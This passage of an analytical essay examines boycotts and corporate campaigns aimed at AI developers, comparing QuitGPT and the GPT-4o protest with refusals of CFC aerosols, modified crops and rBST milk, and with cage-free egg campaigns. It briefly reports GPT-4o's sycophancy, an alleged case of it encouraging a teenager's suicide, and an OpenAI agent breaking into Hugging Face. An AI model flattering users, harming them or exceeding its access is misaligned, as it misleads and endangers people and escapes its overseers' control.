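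The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but were still only 2% below the previous week, so much of the fall was probably the normal weekend dip. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday.

Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gained a lot relative to its size. Its US downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and by 51% the next day. It reached the top of Apple's US app store, and on 2 March it passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. Lee also reported that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If Claude had doubled its audience by drawing users only from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its own.

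QuitGPT claims many more participants than the app data can confirm. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported that the campaign claimed 1.5 million participants in the first days after the deal and 2.5 million soon afterwards, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. Even if all 2.5 million had been users who left for good, ChatGPT would have lost fewer than 3 in every 1,000 weekly users, and the total also included people who had only promised to stop or had shared a post. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reported that by June the campaign was claiming four million, based on website signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data".

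| What people did | Reported number | Who counted | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed a pledge on the website | About 17,000 during February | TechRadar's report | Whether they stopped using ChatGPT |
| Cancelled, pledged or shared a post | 2.5 million after the Pentagon deal | QuitGPT | How many did more than share a post |
| Deleted the app | 295% more in one day, US only | Sensor Tower | The total, and how many came back |
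| Cancelled a subscription | More than 200,000 | QuitGPT's estimate | Nobody outside the campaign has verified it |

Only the cancellations in the last row directly reduce revenue, because people can delete the app and keep paying, and most users pay nothing. At $20 a month, 200,000 cancellations would cost OpenAI $48 million a year. ChatGPT had more than 50 million individual subscribers in February, so about 0.4% of them would have left. The organisers also said that these cancellations had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but OpenAI had no listed shares whose price could show such a fall. The figure is equivalent to valuing the lost subscriptions at about 31 times their yearly revenue.

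### What OpenAI changed in its Pentagon contract

OpenAI revised the agreement within days. The wording of the contract is better evidence than what OpenAI's executives said about it, because boycotted companies often respond with publicity. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) found that, in a sample of 221 boycotts, companies advertised their good works more after a boycott began, and the increase was greater when the boycott drew more coverage.

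The contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, according to the extracts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this wording would have let the Pentagon use data sold by brokers, such as people's locations and browsing histories. On 2 March OpenAI published two more clauses. One bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the other extends the ban to deliberate tracking with commercially bought personal data. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

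This is a real but narrow change in the terms of release. It limits what one powerful customer may do with the models, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental, and outsiders can't inspect what happens on a classified network. OpenAI announced no new wording on weapons. The existing clause bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons were impossible under the deal anyway, because its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves. It did not announce any change in how it trains or tests its models.

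Lost sales can hardly explain the revision. OpenAI announced the deal at the end of one week and published the new clauses the following Monday. Even if all 200,000 cancellations had happened that weekend, they would have cost the company $4 million a month, compared with the more than $1 billion a month it took in during 2025.

OpenAI's reputation came under pressure from several groups at once. Sam Altman, its chief executive, asked the Pentagon to rework the contract after a "widespread backlash" over surveillance, according to Axios. The Intercept (2026) also linked the stricter terms to widespread criticism of the contract's vagueness. Inside the company, the researcher Noam Brown wrote that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could make lawful surveillance possible, as TechRadar reported. Altman told employees in a post, which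 he later shared publicly, that the announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The revision's content suggests that detailed criticism mattered more than how many people joined the boycott. OpenAI can see from a cancelled subscription that a customer is unhappy, but not that a clause about private information has a gap. Staff and reporters could point out the gap. The boycott probably helped by giving reporters a story about angry customers, as King's research would lead one to expect. QuitGPT's organisers credited pressure from both the public and employees. Their original demand, that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, was still on their list months later.

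### Usage and revenue after the boycott

OpenAI kept growing. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users on 2 November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). In December OpenAI reported more than 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). In February it had reported 50 million individual subscribers and nine million paying business users. Even if the December total includes business users, ChatGPT gained around 40 million paying users in nine months, or almost 150,000 a day. At that rate, it would have made up for the 200,000 cancellations that QuitGPT claimed in less than two days.

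OpenAI's revenue passed $10 billion in the third quarter, about 50% more than in the second, according to Webrazzi's *OpenAI'ın üç aylık geliri ilk kez 10 milyar doları aştı* (2026). Growth then stopped. At the end of November sales were running at about $50 billion a year, the same as two months before, and quarterly results were nearly 20% below the company's internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The boycott is unlikely to have caused this, because revenue had grown quickly for months after the boycott's peak.

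ChatGPT's loss of market share is not good evidence that the boycott worked either. Its share of the US mobile market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% between January 2025 and January 2026, according to estimates by the research firm Apptopia that Financial News cited. People were already moving to rival chatbots for other reasons before QuitGPT started, so some of those who left in March would probably have left anyway.

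The boycott may still have slowed OpenAI's growth slightly, and no one can observe how many people never signed up because of what they had read. But any such loss was too small to show in the company's totals.

### Where QuitGPT sent its supporters

QuitGPT's organisers told Psst.org, "We are not an anti-AI movement," and the campaign recommended several replacements for ChatGPT. Farrant reported that these included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, as well as smaller services that QuitGPT considered better for privacy, such as Confer and Lumo. The campaign advised strongly against Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

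Good alternatives to ChatGPT made the QuitGPT campaign easy to join. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* quotes the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who supported the campaign, as arguing that effective boycotts are narrow and easy. He compared QuitGPT with the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, which targeted one company in one city. The comparison leaves out important differences. Black residents made up about three-quarters of the Montgomery company's passengers, so losing them was ruinous. They also had no rival bus line to use, and walked or shared cars for more than a year. The buses were integrated only after the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against segregation, in a case separate from the boycott.

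A boycott that sends customers to rivals can reward a rival for a particular policy. Anthropic had accepted the loss of a $200 million contract over the limits it wanted on military use, and new customers made up for some of that loss. At $20 a month, about 830,000 subscribers would have to stay for a year to bring in $200 million. Developers that expect such rewards have a commercial reason to keep similar limits, even though the new customers may bring in less than the lost contract.

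The same boycott does almost nothing to slow the development of more capable models. Money that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic or Google still pays for frontier training, a form of leakage. The boycott may even intensify the race if the developer that loses customers tries to win them back with a more capable model. Switching from ChatGPT to Claude makes sense for someone who wants Anthropic's policy on surveillance to spread, but it achieves very little for someone who thinks that all frontier developers are moving too fast. That person would have to persuade people to give up a useful product altogether, a much harder request that QuitGPT did not make.

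The boycott's demands also had little to do with the most severe risks. The organisers wanted OpenAI to stop political donations and to refuse work on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. They did not ask it to test models for help with bioweapons, let outside experts examine a model before launch, or delay a release. Even if OpenAI had met every demand, those decisions would have stayed the same, though less money for lobbyists might have made binding rules easier to pass.

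### The protest over GPT-4o

Customers have also pressed OpenAI to bring back a model with known safety problems. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warm manner. Users protested at once on Reddit and other sites. Some wrote that they had lost a friend, and others threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Altman promised the next day that paying users could have GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it within days.

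GPT-4o was known to flatter its users and agree with them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. An update in April 2025 made this so much worse that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that this had probably weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the updated model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

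The version that users wanted restored in August did not include that update, but it was still more sycophantic than its replacement, GPT-5, which cut the share of sycophantic replies in OpenAI's tests from 14.5% to less than 6%. Later in August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him and given him advice on methods. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

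The users had reasonable complaints. OpenAI had given them no warning, and the sudden loss of a chatbot can harm people who rely on it for comfort. Withdrawing the model gradually might have been safer than either removing it overnight or restoring it. But their protest worked quickly because they could see the change for themselves. A change in a chatbot's tone is obvious within minutes, and the people who dislike it are paying customers with a clear demand that costs the company little to meet. Users would not have noticed if the company had skipped a test for dangerous capabilities.

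OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, as QuitGPT was starting. QuitGPT listed the distress of GPT-4o's users among its grievances, as evidence that OpenAI had made people emotionally dependent on its product. In August 2025 those users had wanted OpenAI to keep the model available, and OpenAI had agreed in less than a week.

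## Refusal of a whole class of product: aerosols, modified crops and generative AI

QuitGPT's supporters could leave OpenAI and still use a chatbot. People who refuse all generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) don't take their business to a rival developer, so their refusal causes much less leakage. But they give up more. Suppose someone gets $50 a month of benefit from ChatGPT beyond what they pay for it, and would get $48 from Claude (invented numbers). That person would lose $2 of benefit a month by boycotting OpenAI and $50 by giving up chatbots.

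Refusing a product can also cost almost nothing, or even save money, if a substitute does the same job. Buyers have rejected several technologies under these conditions since the 1970s.

### Aerosol sprays

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. About half of the CFCs used worldwide went into aerosol products to push the contents out of the can. The average American household had 30 to 40 spray cans, according to National Geographic (2013).

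Molina and Rowland called for a boycott and ban of CFC hairsprays, deodorants and pesticides, as Andersen, Sherman and colleagues recounted in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). CFC manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested the two chemists were Soviet agents. Then the industry split. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest US maker of aerosol sprays, announced it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The company, now called SC Johnson, recalls that one industry executive urged it to wait for a longer study. Johnson Wax and some competitors, including Gillette, sold CFC-free products and advertised against CFCs.

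US aerosols released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Emissions therefore fell by about 41% before the federal ban began to take effect in October 1978.

Andersen and colleagues go further, saying that almost every American company had switched before the ban. If so, many switched very late. In May 1977 a third to a half of the 2.4 billion cans sold each year still contained CFCs, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Federal agencies had proposed a phase-out in October 1976, so companies that switched after that were partly preparing for a law. Others had started moving to different propellants before anyone knew about the ozone problem. Buyers' refusal explains some of the 41%, but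 the totals don't show how much.

Shoppers saved money by switching to CFC-free products, which typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less, but it was harder to tell which products contained CFCs. The first federal warning labels applied only to foods, drugs and cosmetics shipped after October 1977. Before then, shoppers had to rely on brands' advertising or avoid spray cans altogether.

The danger was real, and the National Academy of Sciences affirmed in September 1976 that CFCs affect the ozone layer. But households refused CFCs only as spray propellants. About 40% of US CFC emissions came from other uses, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, which households did not give up. The makers of that equipment kept denying the science and claiming that alternatives were unsafe or unavailable. Most of Europe also kept using CFC sprays, even though European sprays sold in the United States after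 the ban contained no CFCs.

### Modified food and modified wheat

European shoppers did not reject genetically modified food at first. In February 1996 the British supermarket chains Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling a purée made from modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cost less than the ordinary kind, and sold well.

That autumn the first modified soya arrived from the United States, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. A large share of processed foods contain soya, so shoppers couldn't easily avoid the modified kind. Many had also lost trust in food regulators, because the British government had admitted that March that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. In August 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that modified potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society later judged the research flawed, but by then sales of the tomato purée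 had fallen sharply.

A few retailers then made the decision for everyone. Iceland, a frozen-food chain, removed modified ingredients from its own-brand products in May 1998. Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Carrefour of France and other European chains followed in March 1999, and Tesco and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé did the same within weeks. These companies could buy ordinary soya from Brazil, where modified soya was not yet legal, and check it with DNA tests and suppliers' records. Keeping it separate cost extra, but a biscuit contains so little soya that shoppers would hardly have noticed the price difference.

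The US National Academies reviewed the research in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that modified crops on the market were less safe to eat than unmodified ones. The refusal did not extend to animal feed. European livestock kept eating imported modified soya, and EU law requires no label on the resulting meat, milk and eggs. Monsanto, the American company that had developed the soya, continued to sell it elsewhere. American farmers planted herbicide-tolerant varieties on 17% of their soya land in 1997 and 68% in 2001.

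Foreign buyers had much more influence over Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant wheat, because they objected before it went on sale. About half of the US wheat crop went abroad. Millers in Japan, South Korea and Europe warned that they might stop buying American wheat if modified grain could get into it. Farmers who did not want to plant the new wheat could therefore lose their customers, and many opposed it. Monsanto shelved it in May 2004. The millers lost nothing by refusing it, since they could keep buying the wheat they already used. Again there was no evidence of danger to health, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no safety objection when it finished its review that summer.

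Another company, the Argentine firm Bioceres, has since brought modified wheat to market. Argentina approved the company's drought-tolerant variety in 2020 but held back commercial sales until Brazil, its biggest wheat customer, agreed to accept the flour. Brazil has since allowed its own farmers to grow the wheat. The US Department of Agriculture cleared it for cultivation in August 2024, but American growers' organisations want approval in their main export markets before anyone plants it commercially. Foreign buyers still have a strong say in where farmers grow modified wheat, even though all three countries have approved it.

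### Milk from hormone-treated cows

In November 1993 the FDA approved rBST, a synthetic growth hormone made by Monsanto that raises a cow's milk yield by 10% or more. When farmers began using the hormone in 1994, American households did not noticeably cut back on milk, although surveys had suggested that many would.

The refusal that mattered came from companies, more than ten years later. Starbucks removed rBST milk from its American cafés in 2007. In early 2008 Kroger and then Walmart, two of the country's largest grocers, dropped it from their own-brand milk. Monsanto sold its rBST business that August. In Department of Agriculture surveys, the share of American dairy cows receiving the hormone fell from 22% in 2002 to 17% in 2007 and less than 15% in 2014. The fall was gradual, partly because the grocers' promises covered only bottled milk, so farmers could still sell milk from treated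 cows to many makers of cheese and other products.

Drinkers lost nothing by switching to milk from untreated cows. Farmers who stopped using the hormone lost some yield but saved the cost of the drug and some feed. No practical test could distinguish the two kinds of milk, so dairies relied on signed pledges from farmers. The FDA found no significant difference for people who drank the milk, so shoppers who worried about their own health were probably mistaken. Those who worried about the cows had good reason, because treated cows had more udder infections and lameness. Canada rejected the hormone for that reason in 1999, and the European Union banned it.

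### What the successful refusals had in common

| Product | Who refused it | Cost of the substitute | How buyers recognised it | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC sprays | Households and some manufacturers | 8 to 19 cents less per can | Advertising, and labels from late 1977 | Real, to the ozone layer |
| Modified ingredients | Supermarkets and food companies | A small premium | DNA tests and suppliers' records | None shown for consumers |
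| Modified wheat | Foreign millers | Nothing | It was not yet on sale | None shown for consumers |
| rBST milk | Supermarkets and Starbucks | Lower yields for farmers | Farmers' pledges | Real for cows, none shown for drinkers |

In every case buyers had a close substitute at little or no extra cost, because the feature they refused did very little for them. Herbicide tolerance and the higher milk output from rBST benefited farmers, and deodorant worked about as well with another propellant.

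A small number of companies also made most of the decisions. Free riding among households matters much less when Tesco or Walmart can choose for millions of customers. Even with aerosols, where households' own choices mattered more, manufacturers that broke with their industry gave shoppers an alternative and a reason to buy it. These companies competed with one another for customers, and none of the retailers or millers depended on selling the refused technology.

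Someone in the supply chain also had to be able to identify the product. Shoppers rarely could, but supermarkets could demand records and tests from their suppliers.

The refusals stopped where these conditions no longer held. Americans kept their refrigerators, European farmers kept buying modified feed, and rBST milk still went into cheese. Timing seems to have mattered less. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center describes a small window in which people can reject a technology before it becomes entrenched, and the millers did object in time. But the American grocers acted 14 years after the FDA approved rBST, when refusing it was still easy because most farmers had never adopted it.

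The danger a product posed does not explain which refusals succeeded. Only the refusal of CFCs addressed a large danger to people, and it did not extend to their less visible uses. Ease of replacement can matter more than danger, so buyers can force a harmless product off the shelves yet keep using a harmful one that is hard to replace.

### The calls to refuse generative AI

On 18 June 2026 *Le Monde* published a call to boycott consumer generative AI. Its nearly 150 signatories included the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, the comics artist Enki Bilal and the former culture minister Françoise Nyssen, according to Clubic's *Annie Ernaux, Hervé Le Tellier, Enki Bilal... Près de 150 personnalités* (2026). They feared the loss of millions of jobs, weaker thinking skills among young people, and data centres that take clean electricity from other sectors. They did not want to wait for legislators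 to act. According to press summaries collected in Ground News' *IA Generative* (2026), the call was addressed to people who are not forced to use AI, which leaves out many who use it at work.

Carbon (2026), in *Quand les gauchistes veulent boycotter l'intelligence artificielle !*, attacked the boycott call as an application of the precautionary principle, which he considers the greatest obstacle to innovation. He also warned that curbing AI at home is risky. His objection may hold for a law, but a boycott is easier to reverse because people can go back to a chatbot whenever they like. Like QuitGPT's demands, however, the call has little to do with the gravest risks. A developer could address the concerns about jobs, learning and electricity without making its models harder to misuse or easier to control.

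Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, based his case for a boycott on catastrophic risk. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argued on 9 September that frontier developers were, by their own admission, doing something dangerous without the public's consent. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who had put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and had written that there was not yet a plan to align superintelligence. Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely but worries about engineered pathogens, wars that AI-generated disinformation starts or escalates, and attacks on critical infrastructure.

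Marcus argues that large language models are unreliable and that companies are giving them more and more power to act, including access to the internet. In his view, developers don't know how to make the models trustworthy, and the US government is too close to the industry to intervene. He says the public should therefore boycott the models until developers can show that their systems follow instructions reliably. He wants a pause, not a permanent ban, on building or at least deploying systems that people can't trust. He calls the boycott "a last but possibly necessary resort".

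The incidents of 2026, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, support Marcus's point about giving unreliable systems access to the internet. His technical remedy is less convincing. He wants determinism to become the field's central mission, and notes that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. A developer can make a language model nearly deterministic by having it always choose the most probable next word, but the model would then make the same mistakes every time it got the same input. Search engines are safer mainly because they have a narrow task and few powers to act.

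Marcus expected critics to object that American developers might slow down while Chinese ones continued. He answers that the United States should make a deal with China. He also cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that if developers build something they consider dangerous because they expect China to build it anyway, they should be very sure that China will. Thompson is right to put the burden of proof on those developers, but his argument doesn't show that China would stop. Only governments can make a deal, and Marcus has lost faith in the American one. His boycott would therefore have to persuade politicians as well as reduce developers' revenue.

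Americans who refused aerosols did some good even without an international agreement, because each can they didn't buy kept some CFCs out of the air, whatever Europeans bought. Refusing a chatbot has this direct effect only on risks that depend on how much people use it, such as bad advice, and not on the risk that a model escapes during internal testing.

### Could buyers refuse generative AI?

Generative AI differs from the earlier products most in what buyers would lose by refusing it. A programmer who gives up coding agents, or a small business that stops using a chatbot to draft contracts, loses a benefit that they notice every day. They often have to do the work themselves or pay someone else to do it. Some uses are easier to replace. For example, a magazine that doesn't want AI-generated pictures can hire an illustrator. But more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and most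 of them presumably find it useful.

Avoiding AI completely is harder still. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out that people can cancel ChatGPT and delete AI apps, but AI already runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones. Many of these features have no separate price, so someone who ignores the AI summary above search results, for example, doesn't deprive any company of a sale.

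A retailer could refuse modified soya on its customers' behalf because it had no stake in Monsanto, but the companies best placed to keep AI out of everyday software often sell it themselves. Google runs a search engine and makes the Gemini models, and Microsoft, which makes Word and Excel, is a major shareholder in OpenAI.

Universities and other institutions can still refuse generative AI on behalf of many people. In November 2026 several hundred scientists asked French doctoral schools to act against its use in theses, according to La Relève et La Peste's *Des centaines de scientifiques appellent au boycott de l'IA générative* (2026). They complained of weak arguments, a loss of creativity and papers written partly or wholly by AI. A doctoral school can set a rule for all its students, but it would have trouble detecting breaches, because no test reliably identifies AI-written text.

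Labels might help buyers recognize work made without generative AI. AgoraVox's *Plaidoyer pour un label Sans-IAg* (June 2026) proposed a "no generative AI" label for teaching, culture, journalism, research and business. The label would have to rely on pledges, like the one on rBST-free milk. A publisher could honestly promise that a person wrote a novel, but it would be much harder to promise that nobody used AI for the marketing, the accounts or the printer's software.

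Most of the money also comes from businesses, which a consumer refusal doesn't reach. Clubic's *Boycotter l'IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026) objected to the French call on the grounds that the general public is only part of the market, and asked whether critics should turn to law and regulation instead. If a fifth of consumers gave up chatbots, and they had been paying as much on average as those who stayed, OpenAI would lose less than 10% of its revenue and Anthropic about 4%, given how much of each company's revenue comes from businesses.

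Supporters of a refusal can reply that consumers are also employees and voters, so a large public refusal would make managers and politicians take notice. This is plausible, since boycotts of single companies have sometimes worked through publicity. The signatories in France also never claimed that a boycott could replace legislation. But publicity depends on visible participation, and neither the French call nor Marcus's essay has produced a measurable fall in use. Cecile (2026), who fears that AI will do terrible harm, concluded in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* that refusing AI might help but could not get rid of it.

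The wheat case suggests a more realistic kind of refusal. The millers kept buying wheat, but a few large customers rejected one version before its release, and the seller knew exactly what they would accept instead. Businesses that depend on AI could similarly refuse, for example, any new agent that outside experts have not tested, while continuing to use the models they already have. They would give up much less than Marcus asks, and a developer would know what it had to do to make the sale.

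## Campaigns for specific safety commitments

Campaigners who buy nothing from a company can also make a precise demand of it. In a corporate campaign, they ask one company for one change that outsiders can check, threaten its reputation if it refuses, and stop when it agrees. QuitGPT, by contrast, had several demands and relied on customers leaving. A corporate campaign can succeed without reducing sales if managers expect the bad publicity to cost more than the change. King found that media attention predicts concessions better than lost sales do, which gives some reason to think this can work.

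### The steps of a campaign

American animal welfare groups refined the method in campaigns against battery cages, which give each hen less space than a sheet of paper. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of this work, described their approach in *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* Where possible, the groups first met a company's managers in private and showed them the campaign they were planning. Many companies agreed at that point. If one refused, the groups organised petitions, protests outside its shops, videos of hens in its supply chain, advertisements near its headquarters and shareholder resolutions. They stopped when the company publicly promised to buy only cage-free eggs, usually by a stated year.

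The groups targeted catering companies first, then fast-food chains, manufacturers and grocers, so that each company could see its competitors agreeing. McDonald's made its promise in September 2015, and Taco Bell, Wendy's and other chains followed within months. Most of the large groups also agreed to campaign on cages alone. Previously, different groups had made different demands, and a company gains little by meeting one demand if another campaign starts the next day.

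Campaigners then have to check whether the company keeps its promise. They read companies' reports, ask suppliers and use outside audits, according to *Tactics In Practice*, a review by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates. If a company backs out, campaigners can start pressing it again. The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* asks people to write to six companies, including Unilever and Aldi Süd, that it accuses of abandoning their pledges.

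### The record on cage-free eggs

More than 3,400 companies worldwide have promised to use only cage-free eggs, according to *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The share of American laying hens that live outside cages rose from 10% to 48% in a decade, according to BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026).

Companies have met a smaller share of their pledges due in 2025 than of those due earlier. Faunalytics reported that by February 2026 they had met 93% of the pledges due by 2024, but only 64% of all those due by the end of 2025. The 64% includes the earlier pledges, so the rate for those due in 2025 must be much lower. It would be 35% if the two groups were the same size. One warning sign was that in September 2025, companies were not reporting progress on 58% of the 1,116 pledges due that year, according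 to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*.

These are percentages of pledges, not eggs, so a small bakery's pledge counts as much as a supermarket chain's. Kroger, one of the largest American grocers, missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. A researcher cited by Faunalytics estimated that for companies to keep all their pledges, 75% of American hens would have to be cage-free by 2025, far more than the actual share.

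Simple promises have lasted much better than complicated ones. Companies met only 6% of the pledges due by 2025 under the Better Chicken Commitment, a standard for chickens raised for meat. Its five requirements cover space, housing, slaughter, breed and outside verification. Cost doesn't obviously explain why cage-free pledges have done better, since the standard adds 6% to 22% to the cost of producing chicken, and cage-free housing adds at least 8% to 19% to the cost of eggs. Campaigners have worked on cages for longer, which probably explains some of the difference. Cages are also easier to check, because anyone who walks into a barn can see them, while identifying a breed takes an expert.

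Companies have also kept their promises much better in some regions than in others. Unilever reports that all its eggs in Europe and North America are cage-free, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania was 7% in 2023, according to *Asia Left Behind* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a campaigners' press release. Unilever has said it will end its worldwide commitment. The hotel company IHG reported that 99.2% of its American hotels complied in 2025, but none of its hotels in Greater China did.

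State laws explain part of the American success. From January 2015, California required all eggs sold in the state to come from hens with room to turn around and spread their wings, and the largest wave of corporate pledges began that year. Eleven states now restrict battery cages, according to The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026). Egg producers that supply these states often need cage-free barns regardless of their customers' pledges, which makes those pledges easier to keep.

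The campaigns probably had an effect of their own. Companies often announced pledges just after campaigners had targeted them, sometimes in joint press releases, and the pledges dwindled when campaigning paused. Faunalytics also cites a study of 44 countries over 13 years in which each new pledge was associated with an increase of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens housed without cages, or 3.5 points per hundred pledges, after allowing for legislation. The pledges may not have caused all of that increase, because companies may be more willing to make them where cage-free farming is already spreading.

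According to Animal Charity Evaluators, estimates of the campaigns' cost-effectiveness range from 12 to 160 hen-years per dollar, where a hen-year is one year of an affected hen's life. These estimates come from past campaigns, and future ones may do worse because campaigners have already won the easiest promises. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that much or all of the American success may have been inevitable after the first pledges, which came before its $3 million in grants.

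### Copying the method in AI

Tyler Johnston, a former animal welfare campaigner, founded The Midas Project in 2024 to try this method on AI companies. In its launch announcement, it described AI risk as partly a market failure. Consumers broadly agree that AI is risky and that the industry should slow down, but they don't connect this with the products they use, and competition pushes even cautious developers to cut corners. Johnston considered regulation the most promising remedy but thought it was coming too slowly. He hoped that campaigns could expose the least responsible companies and get developers to compete on safety, as food companies had on cages.

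Cost is a serious problem for the comparison. Suppose a restaurant chain spends $2 million a year on eggs, and cage-free ones cost 15% more. Switching would cost it $300,000 a year, and a noisy campaign could easily do more damage. Now suppose campaigners ask OpenAI to delay a launch by two months. If the new model would add 5% to the company's sales of about $50 billion a year, the delay would cost more than $400 million, even if no customer moved to a rival. A developer might agree at once to publish a document but fight hard against a delay. Competition may help campaigners in one respect, because a developer afraid of falling behind can't spare much time for protests and unhappy staff.

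AI safety also lacks a demand as clear as "no cages". Campaigners who ask a developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities must also specify which capabilities, who designs the tests, how hard the testers try, and what result would stop a launch. Otherwise the company can agree and change very little. Campaigners for the welfare of meat chickens faced a similar problem before they knew which breeds were healthiest, so they got companies to promise to use whichever breeds a named certifier later approved. AI campaigners could ask developers to accept tests set by a named outside body, but that body would need enough expertise and independence for its approval to be credible.

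Frontier AI also has two features that Animal Charity Evaluators expects to make corporate campaigns less effective: a few producers control most of the supply, and the product is strategically important to a government. However, developers depend on scarce researchers who can easily find another job. One reader of Johnston's announcement suggested that campaigners should therefore aim more at employees, policymakers and investors than at the general public.

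### What The Midas Project has asked for and obtained

The Midas Project's first target was Cognition, the start-up behind the coding agent Devin. It asked Cognition to publish a safety policy based on risk evaluations, as most leading developers had done or promised to do. Johnston chose a small company because it would find a campaign hard to ignore. Animal groups had similarly started with local restaurants before campaigning against McDonald's. Another reader objected that Cognition mostly built on other companies' models, so the gravest risks lay with the developers of those models. Johnston largely agreed, but said a campaign against a giant would need far more resources. The evaluation organisation METR later compared the safety policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Cognition was not among them.

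The Midas Project has since worked largely as a watchdog, checking whether companies keep their promises. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would finish a revised version within three months. The group pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, and the press reported the delay. xAI published the framework in August. By then it had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI models, which requires such a framework, so it had a reason to finish besides public criticism.

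A dispute in February 2026 showed how much the wording of a promise matters. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own policy required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the policy seemed to call for protection against deception and sabotage by models at that level. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods.

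The group also organised an open letter in August 2025 with seven questions for OpenAI about its plan to restructure. That October OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general requiring its nonprofit foundation to add, within a year, one director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, accepts that this met the requirement, but objects that only two of the foundation's 11 directors are now independent of the company's board. The attorney general could impose conditions on the restructuring, so this result is weak evidence of what campaigners can achieve alone.

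OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, the fund that opposes candidates who want stricter AI rules. After an intense backlash, Brockman decided not to complete the donation, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). QuitGPT had been demanding an end to such donations since February, but other critics had attacked them too, so the decision can't be credited to any single campaign. Anyone can check the concession, because American political funds have to disclose their donors. It may affect future laws, but it does not change how OpenAI trains or tests its models.

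### Whether AI companies keep their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

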